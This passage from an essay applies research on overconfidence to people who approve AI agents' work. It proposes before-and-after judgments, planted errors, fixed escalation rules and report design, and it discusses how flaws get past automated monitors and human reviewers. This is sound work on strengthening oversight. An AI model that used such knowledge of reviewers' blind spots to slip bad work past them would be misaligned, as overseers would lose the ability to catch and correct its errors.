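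Asking people about missing information lowered their confidence mainly where it was too high. On topics where people were normally overconfident, the excess fell from 15.3 points to 6.8, while on other topics their slight underconfidence barely changed. The difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance. This selectivity would be useful for people like the Canadian intelligence analysts, who were already too cautious. But people have to know enough about a topic to notice what is missing. An analyst who has never heard that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, for example, will not notice that she doesn't know whether a country has any.

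### Spelling out every outcome

If people neglect the alternatives, asking them to give each one a probability seems a natural remedy. Hu and Simmons (2023) expected this to work when they tested it in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* In ten experiments, about 11,000 people recruited online made predictions, such as how many points a football team would score. Some of them divided 100% among ranges of outcomes, such as 13 to 18 points and 19 to 24. Everyone then judged how likely their prediction was to be close.

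Dividing up the probabilities among ranges usually raised confidence by about 2 to 5 percentage points in people who were already overconfident. It made no difference in one experiment and didn't significantly lower confidence in any. Most people gave more than half of the total probability to the three ranges nearest their prediction, which may have convinced them that they had been right. Ticking the ranges that seemed possible didn't raise confidence, but it didn't reliably lower it either.

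Earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion because they looked at the width of people's 90% ranges, which does increase when people fill in every outcome. Hu and Simmons suspect that people put some probability in a box just because the box is there. Of the people who first ticked the ranges they thought possible, more than 60% later gave some probability to ranges they had left unticked. As in Peterson and Pitz's experiments, a wider range doesn't necessarily mean that people trust their answer less.

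The tournament forecasters also gave every outcome a probability, and they were well calibrated, so this format isn't necessarily harmful when people are scored and have a reason to be honest. But an overseer who fills in a long form listing possible failures, and gives nearly all of them a tiny probability, might still become more confident.

### Feedback that people have to work through

Sieck and Arkes tried several kinds of feedback. Their participants, mostly students, read five facts about each of a series of real survey respondents, such as age and how often the person attended religious services. They then predicted whether the respondent thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. Many could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction.

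Telling people the right answer after each of 120 cases did not reduce their overconfidence on the next 60. Showing them a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy did not reduce it either. In the last experiment, 38 students saw such a graph, then recalled both figures, said whether they were overconfident, and worked out how far to adjust. They were overconfident by 6 points on the next set of cases, compared with 10 points for the 37 students who did not do the exercise.

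Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the improvement came entirely from higher accuracy. Students who had done the exercise looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the other group, and got 68% right, compared with 64%. In a separate check without the equation, the exercise lowered confidence from about 75% to 71%, which was still 13 points above accuracy. Discovering their overconfidence helped students most when they could consult the equation.

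### Testing one's knowledge before reading

Kleinberg and Marsh's *Tell me something I don't know* reports experiments in which true and relevant information made people less accurate. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about preventing and managing type 2 diabetes. Some also saw diagrams of causes and effects that contained the information they needed. Among people without diabetes, those who saw the diagrams got 60% right, compared with 75% for those who didn't.

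Other participants first tried to explain in detail how diabetes develops and how treatment controls it, which lowered their opinion of their own understanding. This group got 71% right with or without the diagrams. In a second experiment, a 24-question quiz worked as well as trying to explain. Among people shown the diagrams, those who had taken the quiz got 72% right, compared with 59% for those who hadn't. Learning their quiz scores made no difference.

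Assessing their own knowledge therefore protected people from the harm, but they never did better with the diagrams than without them. The exercise also had no detectable effect on about 100 people who had diabetes and thought they knew more about it, which makes it less promising for experts. Kleinberg and Marsh measured accuracy but not confidence in each answer, so their results don't show whether overconfidence fell.

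### A few cues and a fixed rule

Another approach is to use a formula, which leaves less to judgment. Someone chooses a few cues before seeing the case, works out from past cases how to combine them, and applies the same formula every time. Because redundant cues add so little, a few good ones can capture most of the useful information in a long file. The formula is also perfectly consistent, unlike Slovic's handicappers. The judge can base her confidence on the formula's accuracy in past cases, a figure that doesn't rise as she reads more of the file.

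Sieck and Arkes's equation was right about 74% of new respondents. The best single fact, the respondent's view of sex before marriage, was enough to get 70% right. Students without the equation got 61% or 62% right, barely more than the 60% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time. When students in the first experiment went against the equation, they thought they were right about half the time or more, but they were right only about a quarter of the time.

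Professionals often ignore such formulas. Sieck and Arkes describe a hospital where doctors had to use a simple formula for heart disease during a trial. Once the formula became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients.

The doctors may have worried that the formula wouldn't fit some patients. A formula based on weight, jockey and recent form will still favour a horse that limps into the paddock, and anyone who sees the limp could make a better prediction. Sieck and Arkes's students couldn't have spotted anything like the limp, because they saw only the five facts that the equation used. Their poor record is a reason to distrust hunches, but it doesn't justify ignoring decisive new facts.

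For an overseer, one such fact can outweigh many routine successes. In the earlier example, approving work that was 92% likely to be good gained 0.2 per case, or 200 over 1,000 cases. If one of those approvals destroyed a customer database and lost 500, the total would fall to about −300. An organisation could guard against this by letting overseers escalate work that the rule would approve, but not approve work that the rule would escalate. A mistaken exception would then waste some time but could not let bad work through.

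### What overseers could do

An overseer could read a short summary, write down the probability that the work is good and whether he would approve it, and do the same again after reading the full report. Suppose that over 100 cases his mean confidence rises from 80% to 92%, while the share he judges correctly rises from 79% to 83%. His gain in accuracy justifies only 4 of the 12 extra points of confidence, and he can correct for the other 8. A list of approvals and rejections would not show this excess confidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, that such a list can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping.

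Researchers already use this before-and-after design to measure how much people rely on AI advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). It is less clear whether the design improves judgment. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's answer reduces undue reliance more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three attempts to make people think before accepting AI advice failed. Asking for a rating twice may itself inflate the second one, so some overseers should receive the full report straight away for comparison.

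An overseer may never learn how his approvals turned out, so organisations could plant known errors in some of the work he reviews. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers.

Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test for AI reviewers of scientific papers in which the first errors were far too easy to find. Better ones came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Deletions would also suit tests for overseers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds clean copies to catch false alarms and puts only a few errors in each faulty copy.

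An overseer could easily misread his test score. Suppose he catches 60% of faulty work and never raises a false alarm. If half the test cases are faulty, 71% of the work he approves will be good, but if only 5% of his everyday cases are faulty, 98% will be. He should therefore take his catch rate from the test, but not his general level of confidence. Companies could also track real defects found after review, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests, though this misses any that nobody finds.

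Sieck and Arkes's results suggest that just sending experts their scores would do little, and that they should have to work out the correction themselves. The test cases should also resemble their own work, since Koriat and colleagues mention a training programme that improved calibration, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content.

Finally, before approving anything, the overseer could write down the evidence most likely to change his decision and whether he has looked for it. For the program that ignored refunds, he might write "a refund equal to the charge", which he could try in a minute. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that users need help recognising when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw, and writing this down is an easy way to provide it. If he doesn't know enough to name such evidence, a second AI system could make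 the case against approval. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which AI systems give evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested similar ideas on people who made decisions with AI advice. Prompting them to think of the opposite answer, or showing them how well calibrated they were, brought their confidence in their own judgment closer to their accuracy. Better-calibrated people made better use of good advice, but they relied on bad advice as much as before, which is usually the more harmful mistake for an overseer. An overseer's question would be about the agent's work rather than his own ability, which might make it more effective, but that is a guess.

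*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight is mostly theory and artificial checking tasks. No published trial appears to have tested any of these practices in full on people who approve AI agents' work.

| Practice | Closest test | Status for overseers of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before and after the full report | Committing to an answer before seeing AI advice, with mixed results | Extrapolation |
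| Planted errors with a score to work through | Calibration exercise for students (Sieck and Arkes) | Partly tested: programmers fixed more defects after seeing their results, but with no comparison group (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Naming the evidence most likely to change the decision | General knowledge questions (Koriat and colleagues, Walters and colleagues) | Extrapolation |
| Explaining the task before reading the report | Diabetes questions (Kleinberg and Marsh) | Extrapolation |
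| A fixed rule with exceptions only towards escalation | Equation for survey answers, with no limit on exceptions (Sieck and Arkes) | Extrapolation |

### Why not just shorten the reports?

If extra detail inflates confidence, it makes sense to cut detail that only repeats what the overseer already knows, but cutting anything else is risky. In the earlier example, the full record showed 15 of the 20 faults. If a summary kept only 5 of those, even a reader who caught all 5 would approve as much bad work as the careless reader of the full record. The careless reader could learn to notice more of the 15 faults, which is impossible for someone who sees only the summary.

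*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only what the agents produce. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a coding agent that never fully completed a task when the people guiding it saw only its visible output, because they couldn't trace bugs to their causes. Those people were giving feedback rather than deciding whether to approve the work, but an overseer who rejects work and must say what to fix faces the same difficulty.

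A shorter report would not necessarily make readers less confident. Oskamp's judges were already overconfident after reading a few lines. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the display that made people more confident in wrong answers included a short summary.

Cutting repetition and keeping the evidence would be safer. The report could open with the few facts that most affect the decision and leave the full record for the overseer to search. If he has just written that a refund could change his mind, he will know to look for one in the record.
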